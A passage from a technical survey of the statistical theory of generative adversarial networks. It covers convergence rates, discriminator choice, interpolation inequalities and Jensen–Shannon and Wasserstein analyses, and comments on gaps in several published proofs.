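This leaves 2 < q < ∞, with β between d/q and d/2 and 1/p + 1/q > 1. The two conditions rule out the sparse regime, because they push the sparse exponent above 1/2. In the remaining cases, the best exponent and the best linear exponent differ by less than 0.017 in every dimension. The gap is widest near p = 1 and q = 3.6, with α just above d and β just above d/q. Reaching an error of 0.1 there takes about 225 samples with thresholding and 280 with the best linear estimator, ignoring constants. The earlier example with a fourteenfold saving (d = 4, p = 2, q = 1.2,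 β = 0.5) is excluded, because β would have to be above d/q ≈ 3.3.

The condition is probably stronger than necessary. It is meant to make every test function bounded, so that a network can approximate it at every point. But if the generator's densities and the thresholded estimate all stay below some constant, an error in approximating a test function f matters only through its average size over the cube, and networks can make this average small for any β > 0. A final layer can cap the generator's density, and the thresholded estimate stays bounded when α > d/p because it then converges uniformly. A GAN should therefore be able to achieve the fourteenfold saving too, although the published theorem doesn't cover this case.

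Another gap in the proof is that it assumes every discriminator network of the chosen size is in the Besov ball of test functions. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its kinks limit its smoothness. With q = 2, for instance, a function with a kink has fewer than 3/2 derivatives. Large weights can also make the network far too steep to be in the ball.

Liang's 2017 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the discriminator's functions are smooth enough. Here it is enough to keep only the networks that lie within ε of some test function in F, since d_D is then at most d_F plus about 2ε. The theorem still holds with this change, but there is no simple way to enforce this restriction during training.

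### What the GAN contributes

The main objection to these results is that the smoothed estimate P̃ already attains the minimax rate before training starts. The oracle inequality only limits how much accuracy the GAN loses afterwards. Adversarial training isn't essential to the argument, because any procedure that finds a member of G equally close to P̃ under d_F has the same guarantee.

The GAN turns an estimate that is hard to sample from into one that is easy to sample from. This is useful for the truncated series and the thresholded estimate, which can be negative. Singh and colleagues showed that sampling is statistically no easier than density estimation. By the oracle inequality, it is also no harder, up to a constant, as long as some generator in the class comes close to P.

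The case for training a GAN is much weaker when the data are smoothed with Gaussian noise, because anyone who has the training set can already sample from the smoothed distribution by picking a training point at random and adding noise. The generator removes the need to store the data, but its guarantee allows up to twice the error of the smoothed distribution.

A better defence is that the generator class can remove errors left by the smoothing. When G doesn't contain P̃, training picks the nearest member of G, which may be much closer to P than P̃ is. Suppose that P has the density 1 + t·cos(2πx_1) on the ten-dimensional cube, and that G contains exactly the densities of this form. Under the L² loss, training then amounts to estimating t, and with 10,000 samples the error is about 0.01. The series estimate with α = 2 has noise in every coefficient it keeps, and its error at the minimax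 rate n^(−1/7) is about 0.27, ignoring constants.

The gain in this example comes from knowing the form of the density, not just that it is smooth. Liang conjectures that GANs succeed in practice for a similar reason: realistic distributions may lie between parametric families and general smooth classes, where a well-matched generator and discriminator could exploit the extra structure. If all we know about P is its smoothness, no choice of networks can improve on the rate that P̃ already has.

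## Do GANs reach the rate when trained on the raw samples?

Stéphanovitch and colleagues proved in 2023 that GANs trained on the raw samples can reach the minimax rate, at least when the data lie on a suitable smooth surface. The discriminator has to be too weak to detect that the training data are a finite set of points. Earlier theorems about GANs fitted to raw samples gave slower rates, and this section first explains where their proofs lost accuracy.

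### Three slower bounds

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks for Distribution Estimation*, studied a GAN whose generator and discriminator are both ReLU networks of specified sizes. They assume that the data have a density of smoothness α on a convex region in d dimensions, bounded below by a positive constant. When the error is measured with Hölder test functions of smoothness β ≥ 1, it is at most of order n^(−β/(2β+d)) log² n.

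The smoothness α is missing from this rate because the proof balances two errors that don't depend on it. To come within ε of every test function, the discriminator needs about ε^(−d/β) weights, and fitting W weights to n samples adds a random error of about (W/n)^(1/2). The two errors are equal at ε = n^(−β/(2β+d)). This guarantee is also weaker than the one for the empirical distribution, whose error is n^(−β/d) or n^(−1/2), whichever is slower. According to *An error analysis of generative adversarial networks for learning distributions* (2021), the proof also needs the generator's input noise to have as many dimensions as the data, whereas GANs for images usually have far fewer noise coordinates than pixels.

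Schreuder, Brunel and Dalalyan (2020), in *Statistical guarantees for generative models without domination*, allow the noise to have a lower dimension than the data. They assume that each data point is g*(U), where U is uniform on a d-dimensional cube and g* is a Lipschitz map into the D-dimensional data space. If f is a Lipschitz function of the data, then f(g*(u)) is a Lipschitz function of the noise, so the empirical distribution is as accurate as that of n points in d dimensions. By the oracle inequality, the GAN's Wasserstein-1 error is of order n^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3, plus the generator's approximation error. They cite estimates that d is about 14 for the MNIST images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels.

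This is only the empirical distribution's rate. Schreuder and colleagues doubted that it was optimal and suggested fitting the generator to smoothed data instead. Their analysis of imperfect data is sharper. If the noise has average size σ and an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the samples, the error grows in proportion to σ + ε, and no method can avoid an error of at least 0.1(σ + ε).

Chae (2022), in *Rates of convergence for nonparametric estimation of singular distributions*, was the first of the three to benefit from smoothness. If g* has α + 1 derivatives, which corresponds to a density of smoothness α, a GAN fitted to raw samples can reach a Wasserstein-1 error of order

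n^(−(α+1)/(2(α+1)+d)) + σ,

up to logarithms, where σ is the size of any Gaussian noise in the data. Stéphanovitch and colleagues quote a slower rate for this theorem, n^(−α/(2α+d)). They seem to have overlooked that Chae's smoothness parameter describes the map and not the density.

The table compares the bounds under Wasserstein-1 for d = 10 and α = 2. As before, the sample sizes are for an error of 0.1 and ignore constants and logarithms.

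| Bound | Exponent | Value | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1/(d+2) | 0.083 | 10^12 |
| Schreuder and colleagues | 1/d | 0.100 | 10^10 |
| Chae | (α+1)/(2α+2+d) | 0.188 | 215,000 |
| Minimax rate | (α+1)/(2α+d) | 0.214 | 46,000 |

Chae also proved that no estimator can beat the exponent in the last row and conjectured that some estimator attains it.

Chae compares the GAN with a maximum-likelihood method for the same data. The known bound for that method has an exponent of only 3/26 ≈ 0.115 in this example, and Chae suggests that this may be why GANs often do better in practice. But both figures are upper bounds. Chae thinks it unlikely that the likelihood bound can be improved, but has not proved this.

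### Chae's discriminator

If the discriminator can compute every Lipschitz function, it picks up all the sampling noise in the raw data, and the error is of order n^(−1/d). Chae avoids this with a smaller discriminator class, since the discriminator only has to compare distributions that the generator can produce. For each pair of candidate generators, the class contains the Lipschitz function that best separates their outputs. The loss between any two candidates is then exactly their Wasserstein-1 distance, yet the class is only about as complex as two copies of the generator class.

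Nobody could compute such a discriminator, as Chae acknowledges. The resulting rate is also suboptimal. It matches the rate in Liang's 2017 draft for β = 1, and the cause is the same. A generator that resolves detail up to frequency ζ has about ζ^d free parameters, and Chae's proof allows for noise of about (ζ^d/n)^(1/2) in the discriminators, without reducing this allowance at high frequencies.

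### Approximation errors and covering numbers

Stéphanovitch and colleagues start from a general bound that includes the discount. It has two kinds of ingredient.

The generator's approximation error, Δ_G, is the smallest distance under d_β between P and any distribution the generator can produce. The discriminator's approximation error, Δ_D, is the most we can underestimate the distance between a generated distribution and P by using the discriminator network instead of all test functions of smoothness β.

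The covering numbers measure the size of the network classes. The covering number of a class at accuracy τ is the length of the shortest list of functions such that each member of the class differs from some function on the list by at most τ at every point. Its logarithm is roughly the number of free parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Let N be the sum of the log covering numbers of the generator and discriminator classes at accuracy 1/n.

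For β below d/2, and leaving out smaller terms, the GAN's expected error is at most

Δ_G + Δ_D + C·( δ·(N/n)^(1/2) + n^(−1/2)·δ^(1−d/(2β)) )

for any δ between 0 and 1. The GAN here trains on n real samples and only m = n generated ones.

The number δ separates large functions from small ones. A discriminator applied to a generator's output, f(g(u)), is a function of the d-dimensional noise u with smoothness β. However the networks work, the class of all such functions has a covering number of about exp(τ^(−d/β)) at accuracy τ. The second term is the sampling error from this class at sizes above δ. What remains has size at most δ, so its average over n samples has a sampling error of about δ/√n. Since there are about e^N functions, the largest deviation is about δ·(N/n)^(1/2).

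Now let both networks resolve detail up to ζ = n^(1/(2α+d)), so that N is about ζ^d, and set δ = ζ^(−β). Both terms become

ζ^(−β)·(ζ^d/n)^(1/2) = ζ^(−(α+β)),

which is the minimax rate. In the running example with 46,000 samples, ζ is about 2.15. The noise would be about 0.215 without the factor ζ^(−β), and the factor reduces it to 0.1.

The networks' approximation errors must be equally small. For the generator, Stéphanovitch and colleagues use sums of periodic wavelets up to frequency ζ, with small networks computing the wavelets. The units are tanh or squared ReLU, because a ReLU network cannot reproduce a wavelet's higher derivatives. Such a generator can miss g* by about ζ^(−(α+1)) at some points, which is larger than the required ζ^(−(α+β)) when β is above 1. The effect on Δ_G is smaller because the error consists of frequencies above ζ, and the slope of a test function, which has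 β − 1 derivatives, contains little at those frequencies. This adds a factor of ζ^(−(β−1)), so Δ_G is about ζ^(−(α+β)), as required.

The discriminator is harder, and Stéphanovitch and colleagues treat three settings.

### Any smooth map

In the most general setting, the only assumption is that P is the distribution of g*(U) for some map g* with α + 1 derivatives. The noise U is uniform on a d-dimensional torus, a cube whose opposite faces are joined. The map may send a region of the torus to a single point, which then has positive probability, and its image may have corners or cross itself.

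Stéphanovitch and colleagues use Chae's idea. They take a finite list of generators and, for each pair, the test function of smoothness β that best separates the two. With the discount in the bound, this GAN attains the minimax rate for any chosen β between 1 and α + 1, up to logarithms. For β = 1 this settles Chae's conjecture, apart from the logarithms and the use of a torus instead of a cube. The GAN still attains the rate with noisy data, as long as the noise never exceeds the minimax rate, which is 0.1 in the running example with 46,000 samples.

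This result shows what is possible in principle. With 46,000 samples, the generator has about 2,000 parameters per output coordinate, ignoring constants. A list of generators therefore has more than e^2000 members, and each pair of generators needs its own discriminator.

### How a weak discriminator smooths the data

Constructing an explicit discriminator network requires a different idea. Suppose 100 points are spaced evenly around a circle of circumference 1. Any wave with a frequency from 1 to 99 averages zero over these points, just as it does under the uniform distribution on the circle. At frequency 100, the wave cos(2π·100x) averages 1 over the points and 0 under the uniform distribution. A discriminator therefore needs frequencies up to 100 to distinguish the points from the uniform distribution.

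So limiting the discriminator's frequencies smooths the data without requiring a smoothed estimate, as in the corrected version of Singh and colleagues' theorem on the cube. A generator that copies the training points no longer has an advantage over one that produces the right smooth distribution, because the discriminator can barely distinguish them.

A discriminator that can compute all test functions of smoothness β is too sensitive. Tang and Yang showed that the loss between two independent sets of n samples from the same smooth distribution on a surface is about n^(−β/d), up to logarithms. For d = 10, β = 1 and 46,000 samples, that is about 0.34, whereas the best achievable error is about 0.1. So with a perfect Wasserstein-1 discriminator, a fresh set of samples from the true distribution would be further from the training data than the error we are aiming for.

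Chae and Stéphanovitch et al. both connect this to experiments by Jan Stanczuk and co-authors, who found that Wasserstein GANs do not approximate the Wasserstein distance well, and that a generator fitted with the exact distance performs poorly in a simple simulation. On this view, the discriminator's poor approximation of the distance is useful.

Stéphanovitch and colleagues first apply the idea to densities of smoothness α that fill D-dimensional space. Their discriminator is a sum of wavelets up to frequency ζ, and their estimate reaches the minimax rate from raw data, up to logarithmic factors, for all β from 1 to α. But the "generator" here is a density network, like those of Liang and of Singh and colleagues, not a sampler.

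Each wavelet's weight in this discriminator can vary independently within fixed limits, so the best discriminator sets every weight to its limit, with the sign that widens the gap. The GAN's loss is therefore a weighted sum of the gaps between wavelet averages and can be computed without adversarial training.

### The theorem for surfaces

The main theorem concerns a sampler on a d-dimensional surface in D-dimensional space. The map g* again has α + 1 derivatives, with α ≥ 1, but it must also be one-to-one. Its image must not bend too sharply or come too close to itself. The slope of g* must stay above a fixed positive constant in every direction, so that g* never flattens the torus. Under these conditions, P has a density with respect to surface area, and that density has smoothness α.

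Under these conditions, there are generator and discriminator networks for which a GAN fitted to the raw samples has expected error at most

C·(log n)^c · max( n^(−(α+β)/(2α+d)), n^(−1/2) ).

A single trained generator achieves this for every β from 1 to α + 1. The discriminator is again a sum of wavelets in the D-dimensional space, cut off at frequency ζ. The smoothness of the discriminator class is set to α + 1 when α + 1 is below d/2.

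The discriminator's values matter only on the generator's surface, which has dimension d. Only about ζ^d wavelets of width 1/ζ touch this surface, so the relevant covering number depends on d. Counting all of the roughly ζ^D parameters of a wavelet class in D dimensions would give too slow a rate. The constant in the proof still grows at least exponentially with D.

### From the weakest loss to the others

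The discriminator has smoothness α + 1, so the natural result is a rate for β = α + 1, the weakest loss that the theorem covers. The step from there to stronger losses such as Wasserstein-1 relies on the smoothness of both distributions, as it does for Stéphanovitch's 2024 estimator. For two distributions that satisfy the conditions of the theorem and are already fairly close, Stéphanovitch and colleagues proved that

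d_β ≤ C·(d_(α+1))^((α+β)/(2α+1)) for 1 ≤ β ≤ α + 1,

up to logarithms. Mathematicians call this an interpolation inequality.

We can see where the power comes from by comparing two densities on the cube. Suppose their difference is concentrated around frequency r and has mean-square size s. Since both densities have smoothness α, s is at most about r^(−α). The loss d_β is about r^(−β)·s. Write τ for the loss at α + 1, so τ = r^(−(α+1))·s, which is at most r^(−(2α+1)). This means that r is at most τ^(−1/(2α+1)). Therefore

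d_β = r^(α+1−β)·τ ≤ τ^(1 − (α+1−β)/(2α+1)) = τ^((α+β)/(2α+1)).

The case of surfaces is harder because the two distributions usually lie on different surfaces. The proof first moves each generated point onto the true surface with a smooth map, which adds an error that depends only on how far apart the surfaces are. Both distributions then have densities on the same surface, and an argument like the one above compares them. The map works only if the generator's surface is already close to the true one, so the inequality applies only when n is large enough.

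The rest is arithmetic. If the loss at α + 1 shrinks at its minimax rate n^(−(2α+1)/(2α+d)), then raising it to the power (α+β)/(2α+1) gives

n^(−(α+β)/(2α+d)),

which is the minimax rate for β. With d = 10 and α = 2, the loss at β = 3 is n^(−5/14). For Wasserstein-1 the power is 3/5, which gives n^(−3/14). At 46,000 samples, an error of about 0.02 at β = 3 becomes an error of 0.1 under Wasserstein-1.

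The same inequality closes a hole in the argument for β = α + 1. Cutting off the discriminator at ζ changes some test functions by as much as ζ^(−(α+1)), while the target rate is the much smaller ζ^(−(2α+1)). But the omitted part of a test function has a slope of only about ζ^(−α), and the average of such a function can differ between the GAN's distribution and P by at most its slope times their Wasserstein-1 distance. If x is the expected loss at α + 1, interpolation bounds that distance by x^((α+1)/(2α+1)), so up to constants and logarithms

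x ≤ ζ^(−α)·x^((α+1)/(2α+1)) + ζ^(−(2α+1)).

If the first term on the right is larger, dividing through gives x^(α/(2α+1)) ≤ ζ^(−α), so x ≤ ζ^(−(2α+1)). If the second is larger, the same bound holds immediately. Differences that the discriminator cannot detect matter less as the generator gets closer to P.

If the data are smoother than the loss requires, Stéphanovitch and colleagues recommend a discriminator as smooth as the data, even when the GAN will be evaluated in Wasserstein-1 distance.

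### Very smooth data

When α + 1 is above d/2, the argument has to change. The loss at α + 1 cannot fall faster than n^(−1/2), which is slower than n^(−(2α+1)/(2α+d)), so interpolating from it would give too slow a rate for Wasserstein-1. With d = 10 and α = 6, we would get n^(−0.269), while the minimax rate is n^(−0.318).

Capping the discriminator's smoothness at d/2 solves this, because the GAN attains n^(−1/2) there, up to logarithms. Interpolating from d/2 then gives the minimax rate by the same arithmetic as for Stéphanovitch's 2024 estimator. In the example, n^(−1/2) is raised to the power (α+β)/(α+d/2) = 7/11, which recovers the exponent 0.318. For β above d/2, the test functions form a smaller class, so the n^(−1/2) bound still holds.

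The 2023 paper's interpolation inequality for surfaces starts only from α + 1, so it does not quite justify this step. The same paper states the more flexible version for densities that fill the space, and Stéphanovitch's 2024 paper on surfaces gives the version that starts from d/2.

### What the theorem requires

The torus is the most restrictive assumption. For d = 1 the data must form a closed loop, and for d = 2 a surface with the topology of a doughnut, so a sphere is excluded. Photographs of an object turning about one axis form a loop, but photographs of it in every orientation do not form a three-dimensional torus. The surface must be in one piece, so it cannot represent two unconnected kinds of image. It also cannot have an edge, which again rules out features such as brightness.

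Because the slope of g* cannot approach zero, the density must stay above a positive constant on the surface. The minimax rate on the cube holds without this condition. The theorem for surfaces also does not cover data that fill the whole space, because a torus of dimension D cannot fit into D-dimensional space without overlapping itself.

The network sizes depend on α and d, so the user must know both. Stéphanovitch and colleagues do not track the power of log n either, and they expect the power in their bound to be larger than necessary. The interpolation inequality alone contributes four logarithmic factors. At 46,000 samples, log n is about 11, so a single factor of log n would turn an error bound of 0.1 into one larger than 1.

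Stéphanovitch and colleagues call both networks computable in practice, which seems too optimistic in high dimensions. The discriminator, as defined, has a weight for every wavelet in a D-dimensional box, which makes at least 6^D weights at the coarsest scale alone. With D = 100 this is more than 10^77. The generator has to pass a test that compares its outputs at pairs of points on a grid over the torus, to keep its surface from nearly touching itself. With d = 10 the grid has more than 10^20 points. One could probably replace both with versions that need less computation, but the theorem would then need a new proof.

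Finally, the theorem assumes that the GAN's optimisation problem is solved exactly. The best discriminator for a fixed generator is easy to describe, but the generator's weights enter the loss through the wavelets, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. The paper reports no experiments.

### Beyond the torus

*Generative model for optimal density estimation on unknown manifold* (Stéphanovitch, 2025) does without the torus. The method is still adversarial, and Stéphanovitch presents it as an extension of the Wasserstein GAN, but it has several generators instead of one. Any smooth distribution on a closed surface is a weighted mixture of pieces, each the image of d-dimensional Gaussian noise under a map with α + 1 derivatives. The method learns the maps and the weights. To draw a sample, it picks a piece at random according to the weights and passes noise through that piece's map.

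Separately learned pieces may not fit together, but the interpolation inequality requires the estimate to lie on a smooth closed surface. Stéphanovitch solves this with a 2020 method by Charles Fefferman and co-authors for building a smooth surface through a cloud of points. The resulting distribution has a smooth density on a surface as smooth as the true one. The proof then uses β = d/2 as an intermediate step, as in the case of very smooth data, and shows that a single estimate attains the minimax rate for every β ≥ 1, up to logarithmic factors.

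The surface can now be a sphere or any other closed surface, but it still cannot have an edge. The density must still stay above a positive constant, and its smoothness must be known and greater than 1. Unlike the 2023 paper, this one includes experiments. On synthetic and real data, the method matched or outperformed Wasserstein GANs and score-based models, which generate data by removing noise step by step.

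## What if a GAN is judged by a stricter measure than the one it was trained on?

On the cube, where distributions have densities, total variation is a natural measure of error because it limits the error in the probability of every event. But a GAN trains on the loss its discriminator network can compute, which may be much weaker.

Suppose the discriminator computes only functions ax + bx² with a² + b² ≤ 1. The loss then depends only on the averages of x and x². A standard normal distribution and a fair coin that lands on −1 or 1 have the same two averages, so the loss between them is zero, but their total variation distance is 1. If the target is normal and the generator can produce only normal distributions, a loss of zero means the two distributions are identical, because these averages determine a normal distribution. A generator that can also produce the coin flips could reach zero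 loss and still be at a total variation distance of 1 from the target.

Economists have long fitted simulators by matching a fixed list of K averages, a procedure called the simulated method of moments. Liang points out that this procedure is a GAN with a very small discriminator class. Its sampling error is of order (K/n)^(1/2), but only under the loss that those K averages define.

### Discriminators that can compute the density ratio

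The second half of Liang's 2021 paper gives a condition under which a small training loss implies a small total variation distance. Let P be the data distribution with density p, and Q a generated distribution with density q. Pinsker's inequality states that 2·TV² is at most KL(P‖Q). Applying it in both directions and adding gives

4·TV(P, Q)² ≤ KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) = ∫ (p − q) log(p/q) dx.

The right-hand side is the average of log(p/q) under P minus its average under Q. If some discriminator is within ε of log(p/q) at every point, then 4·TV² is at most the training loss between P and Q plus 2ε.

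The oracle inequality bounds that loss for the trained generator. Ignoring constants, and with at least as many generated samples as real ones, the result is

E TV² ≤ A_1 + A_2 + (V log n / n)^(1/2).

- **A_1** is the error of the best discriminator in approximating log(p/q), for the least favourable Q that the generator can produce. It has to cover every such Q because training might select any of them.
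- **A_2** is the square root of η, where η is the largest value of |log(p/q)| for the best generator.
- **V** is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of the size of a function class that for networks is roughly the number of weights times the depth. It covers the discriminator alone and, for the noise in the generated samples, the discriminator applied to the generator's output.

The square root in A_2 is unnecessary. The largest |log(p/q)| is η, so the inequality above gives (2·TV)² ≤ η·(2·TV), which means 2·TV ≤ η. The gap for any bounded discriminator is therefore of order η. If the best generator's density is within 1% of p everywhere, this term falls from about 0.1 to about 0.01.

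The bound also requires P and Q to have the same support, because log(p/q) is infinite wherever only one density is zero. Liang gives a second version that replaces log(p/q) with (√p − √q)/(√p + √q), which lies between −1 and 1, and writes that similar results then hold without a common support. But the term that replaces A_2 is the largest absolute value of this ratio for the best generator. Unless that generator has the same support as the data, the value is 1 and the bound is uninformative.

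### Tuning the two networks together

In ordinary density estimation we tune one quantity, such as the cutoff ζ, to balance bias against noise, but here we have to choose two classes.

| Change | A_1 | A_2 | Sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger discriminator class | Falls or stays the same | Stays the same | Rises |
| Larger generator class | Rises or stays the same | Falls or stays the same | Rises through the generated samples |

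A larger generator class can raise A_1 because it may contain distributions that are far from P but that the discriminator can't distinguish from P, like the coin in the example above. Generating more samples removes the extra noise, but a larger A_1 requires a larger discriminator, which adds noise from the real data.

Liang calls this joint choice "pair regularization". The ideal discriminator class contains exactly the functions log(p/q) for all possible data densities p and generated densities q. If the generator class also contains P, both approximation terms vanish, and enlarging either class only adds noise. Chae's discriminator for Wasserstein-1 follows the same principle, with one test function for each pair of candidate generators. Liang compares pairs by their upper bounds, so a pair with a worse bound may still perform better.

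### Leaky-ReLU networks and Gaussians

Liang works out two examples in which the data come from the generator's own family. In one, the generator has L layers of d units each, with invertible weight matrices and the leaky-ReLU activation max(t, at) for some a between 0 and 1. The input is uniform noise on the cube. Such a network stretches space by a constant factor within each region where no unit changes sign, so its output density is piecewise constant. Each unit with a negative input multiplies the density by 1/a. To find log q(x), we can run the generator backwards from x and count those units. A network of about the same size as the generator can do this, and the difference between two such networks is log(p/q). This gives

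E TV² ≤ C·(d²L² log(dL) · log n / n)^(1/2).

In the other example, the data are Gaussian with unknown mean and covariance, and the generator is linear. The log-ratio of two Gaussian densities is a quadratic function of d variables, which has about d² coefficients. The bound on E TV² is therefore of order (d² log d / n)^(1/2).

The n^(−1/2) rates that Liang calls parametric are for the square of total variation. Total variation itself falls only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data, while an optimal parametric method needs 4 times as much. For Gaussians in ten dimensions and an error of 0.1, Liang's bound requires about 2.3 million samples, ignoring constants, whereas the optimal number is of order d²/0.01 = 10,000. Liang's claim of near-optimality is about the dimension. For a fixed accuracy, n has to grow like d², and the bound matches this up to a logarithmic factor.

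Both proofs also have gaps. The proof for the leaky-ReLU example treats every generated density as positive on the whole cube, but the output fills a bounded region that depends on the weights, so two generators usually have different supports. The theorem also fails when L = 1, because there are no units to count, so the discriminator computes only constants and every generator has zero loss. The general bound assumes that all discriminators lie between −B and B for a fixed B, but no nonconstant quadratic function does.

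A different discriminator class closes these gaps and gives the true parametric rate. For every pair of candidate densities, it contains the function that equals 1 where the first density exceeds the second and 0 elsewhere. Two candidates P and Q, with densities p and q, differ most in the probability they assign to the set where p > q, so the training loss between them is exactly their total variation distance. These functions need about as many parameters as before (for the leaky-ReLU networks, a few more units must check that the recovered noise lies in the cube). By the oracle inequality, the total variation error is at most twice the sampling noise, which is of order (V/n)^(1/2). Yannis Yatracos built estimators from such sets in 1985. But gradient descent can't train on step functions, which are flat away from their jumps, so in practice a GAN would need a smoothed version.

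### Smooth densities and weak discriminators

A discriminator doesn't need to compute density ratios if the true density is smooth. *Density estimation using the perceptron* (2023) shows that a very small discriminator class is then enough for almost minimax total variation error. A perceptron is a single unit that outputs 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, so the loss is the largest difference between the masses that two distributions give to the same half-space.

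The interpolation argument from the previous section explains why this works. Averaged over all half-spaces, the squared gap weights an error at frequency r by r^(−(d+1)), as if the test functions had smoothness (d+1)/2. This is just above d/2, so the raw sample is already accurate to order n^(−1/2). If the true density and the fitted one both have smoothness α, interpolating to β = 0 gives

(n^(−1/2))^(α/(α+(d+1)/2)) = n^(−α/(2α+d+1)).

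The minimax exponent has d in place of d + 1, so training with the weak discriminator slows the rate as much as one extra dimension would. With d = 10 and α = 2, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 32 million samples instead of 10 million.

*Smooth transport map via diffusion process* (2024) uses a richer discriminator class to avoid this loss. A single GAN estimate attains the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, for every test-function smoothness β > 0. The proof again relies on the generator maps being smooth enough that every fitted density has smoothness α.

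### The original GAN objective

In Goodfellow's original GAN, the discriminator's output h(x) is a probability that x is real, and the generator minimises the largest value over h of

½ E_P log h(X) + ½ E_Q log(1 − h(Y)).

With the best discriminator, h = p/(p + q), this equals JS(P, Q) − log 2, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences of P and Q from their half-and-half mixture. It ranges from 0 to log 2 ≈ 0.69. It is not an adversarial loss, because if we replace a small share t of P with Q, the gap between any function's averages before and after the change is proportional to t, while for overlapping densities the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is of order t².

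Belomestny, Moulines and colleagues (2021), in *Rates of convergence for density estimation with generative adversarial networks*, proved that the original GAN can attain the minimax rate under this divergence. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most of order

(log n / n)^(2α/(2α+d)) + log(1/δ)/n,

and no estimator can beat n^(−2α/(2α+d)) in expectation. The GAN trains on raw samples. An unrestricted discriminator would make this impossible, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a finite sample and any distribution with a density is log 2. The limited size of the network does the smoothing here, as it does for the Wasserstein GANs of the previous section.

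The exponent is twice the one in the rate for β = 0 because the JS divergence behaves like a squared distance. Belomestny and colleagues show that JS(P, Q) lies between 0.25 and 0.35 times ∫ (p − q)²/(p + q) dx. If the densities stay between two positive constants, this integral is comparable to the squared L² distance. Even without that condition, TV² is at most 2·JS, so the GAN's total variation error is at most of order (log n / n)^(α/(2α+d)), which is the minimax rate up to the logarithm.

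### Noise that shrinks near the truth

Biau, Sangnier and colleagues (2018), in *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs*, had already bounded the error of the original GAN. Let N be the total number of weights in the two networks, and let Δ be their combined approximation error, measured in Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their bound, as Belomestny and colleagues restate it, is of order

Δ + (N/n)^(1/2).

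The newer bound is, up to logarithms,

Δ + (Δ·N/n)^(1/2) + N/n.

With 1,000 weights, 100,000 samples and Δ = 0.01, the noise terms fall from 0.1 to 0.02.

The bound improves because the objective varies little from sample to sample when the generated distribution is close to the true one. The best discriminator is then close to ½ everywhere, so log h(X) hardly changes between samples and its average has little noise. Belomestny and colleagues show that the variance is at most a constant times the current divergence plus the discriminator's shortfall from the best possible h. If x is the GAN's divergence from the true distribution, the argument reduces to x ≤ Δ + C·(x·N/n)^(1/2) plus smaller terms, which implies that x is at most of order Δ + N/n. The proofs of Liang and of Biau and colleagues instead bound the noise by its largest value over the whole discriminator class, so neither gives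 a total variation rate better than n^(−1/4). Biau and colleagues also proved a central limit theorem for the generator's weights, which suggests that the true rate in a parametric model is n^(−1/2).

For smooth densities, networks that resolve detail up to frequency ζ have about ζ^d weights and approximate the density to within ζ^(−α). The divergence scales with the square of this error, so Δ is about ζ^(−2α). Setting ζ^(−2α) equal to ζ^d/n gives the usual cutoff ζ = n^(1/(2α+d)) and the minimax rate n^(−2α/(2α+d)). The older bound gives only the slower rate n^(−2α/(4α+d)). Suppose d = 10 and α = 3, and the target is a divergence of 0.01, which is roughly a total variation error of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the newer bound requires about 215,000 samples and the older one about 21.5 million.

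### What the Jensen–Shannon theorem requires

The theorem assumes that the data are distributed as g*(U), where the noise U is uniform on the d-dimensional cube and g* is a one-to-one map of the cube onto itself with α + 1 derivatives, for α > 2. The map may stretch or shrink distances by at most a factor Λ, so the density lies between Λ^(−d) and Λ^d. The noise must have as many dimensions as the data, which excludes data on lower-dimensional surfaces.

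Both networks use the squared ReLU, max(x, 0)². With an ordinary ReLU, the generator's first derivatives would jump, and so would its density, which depends on them. The discriminator's output must also stay away from 0 and 1, by a margin of about Λ^(−2d) if it is to compute every ratio p/(p + q). The constants in the proof grow like the inverse square of this margin. With Λ = 2 and d = 10, they exceed 10^12.

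The published proof also has a gap. The discriminator must approximate p/(p + q) for every generator in the class, and the proof assumes that they all have α + 1 bounded derivatives, but the definition of the class bounds only two. Restricting the class to networks whose values and first derivatives are close to those of some map with α + 1 bounded derivatives should close the gap, but this restriction would be hard to enforce in training.

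Biau and colleagues varied the discriminator's depth in an experiment on a one-dimensional logistic density with 100,000 samples. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the generated and true densities fell as they increased the depth from two layers to five. Their theory predicts this decline when the approximation error falls.

### Other divergences

Jensen–Shannon and KL are f-divergences, which have the form ∫ q·f(p/q) dx for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Each can be written as the largest value over h of E_P h − E_Q f*(h), where f* is another convex function determined by f. A GAN can train on any of them by using a network as h. These objectives are not adversarial losses in the sense used here, because they average f*(h) rather than h under Q.

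The theory for this family is less complete. *Statistical Error Bounds for GANs with Nonlinear Objective Functionals* (2024) studies the error of GANs with such objectives. *Bounds on Lp errors in density ratio estimation via f-divergence loss functions* (2024) gives upper and lower bounds for the discriminator's task of estimating p/q from samples. *Graph-Informed Adversarial Modeling* (2026) prefers Jensen–Shannon to KL in its experiments because Jensen–Shannon is symmetric and stays finite when the supports only partly overlap, which tends to make training more stable.

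### The original objective with Lipschitz discriminators

For data on thin surfaces, we can keep Goodfellow's objective but judge the result by Wasserstein-1. *A Wasserstein perspective of Vanilla GANs* (Kunkel and Trabs, 2024) writes the discriminator as h = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) and requires f to be Lipschitz. Under this restriction, the training loss no longer jumps to its maximum when the supports are disjoint. For small distances, it lies between constant multiples of W_1² and W_1.

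The square arises because the logarithms penalise large values of f. Suppose the averages of f under P and Q differ by g, and its mean square is about s under both. Multiplying f by t then gives a loss of about tg/2 − t²s/4, which is largest at t = g/s, where it is about g²/(4s). Kunkel and Trabs give an example with two equal point masses a distance 1/4 apart. Shifting both by γ < 1/4 produces a Wasserstein-1 distance of γ, but a loss of order γ² when f is restricted to straight lines.

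Kunkel and Trabs therefore bound the GAN's Wasserstein-1 error at a rate of n^(−1/(2d)), where d is the dimension of the noise, while Schreuder and colleagues obtained n^(−1/d) for Wasserstein GANs. For d = 10, an error of 0.1 would take 10^20 samples instead of 10^10. Kunkel and Trabs conclude that the original GAN can't be expected to match the Wasserstein GAN's rate, which they see as consistent with its weaker performance in practice.

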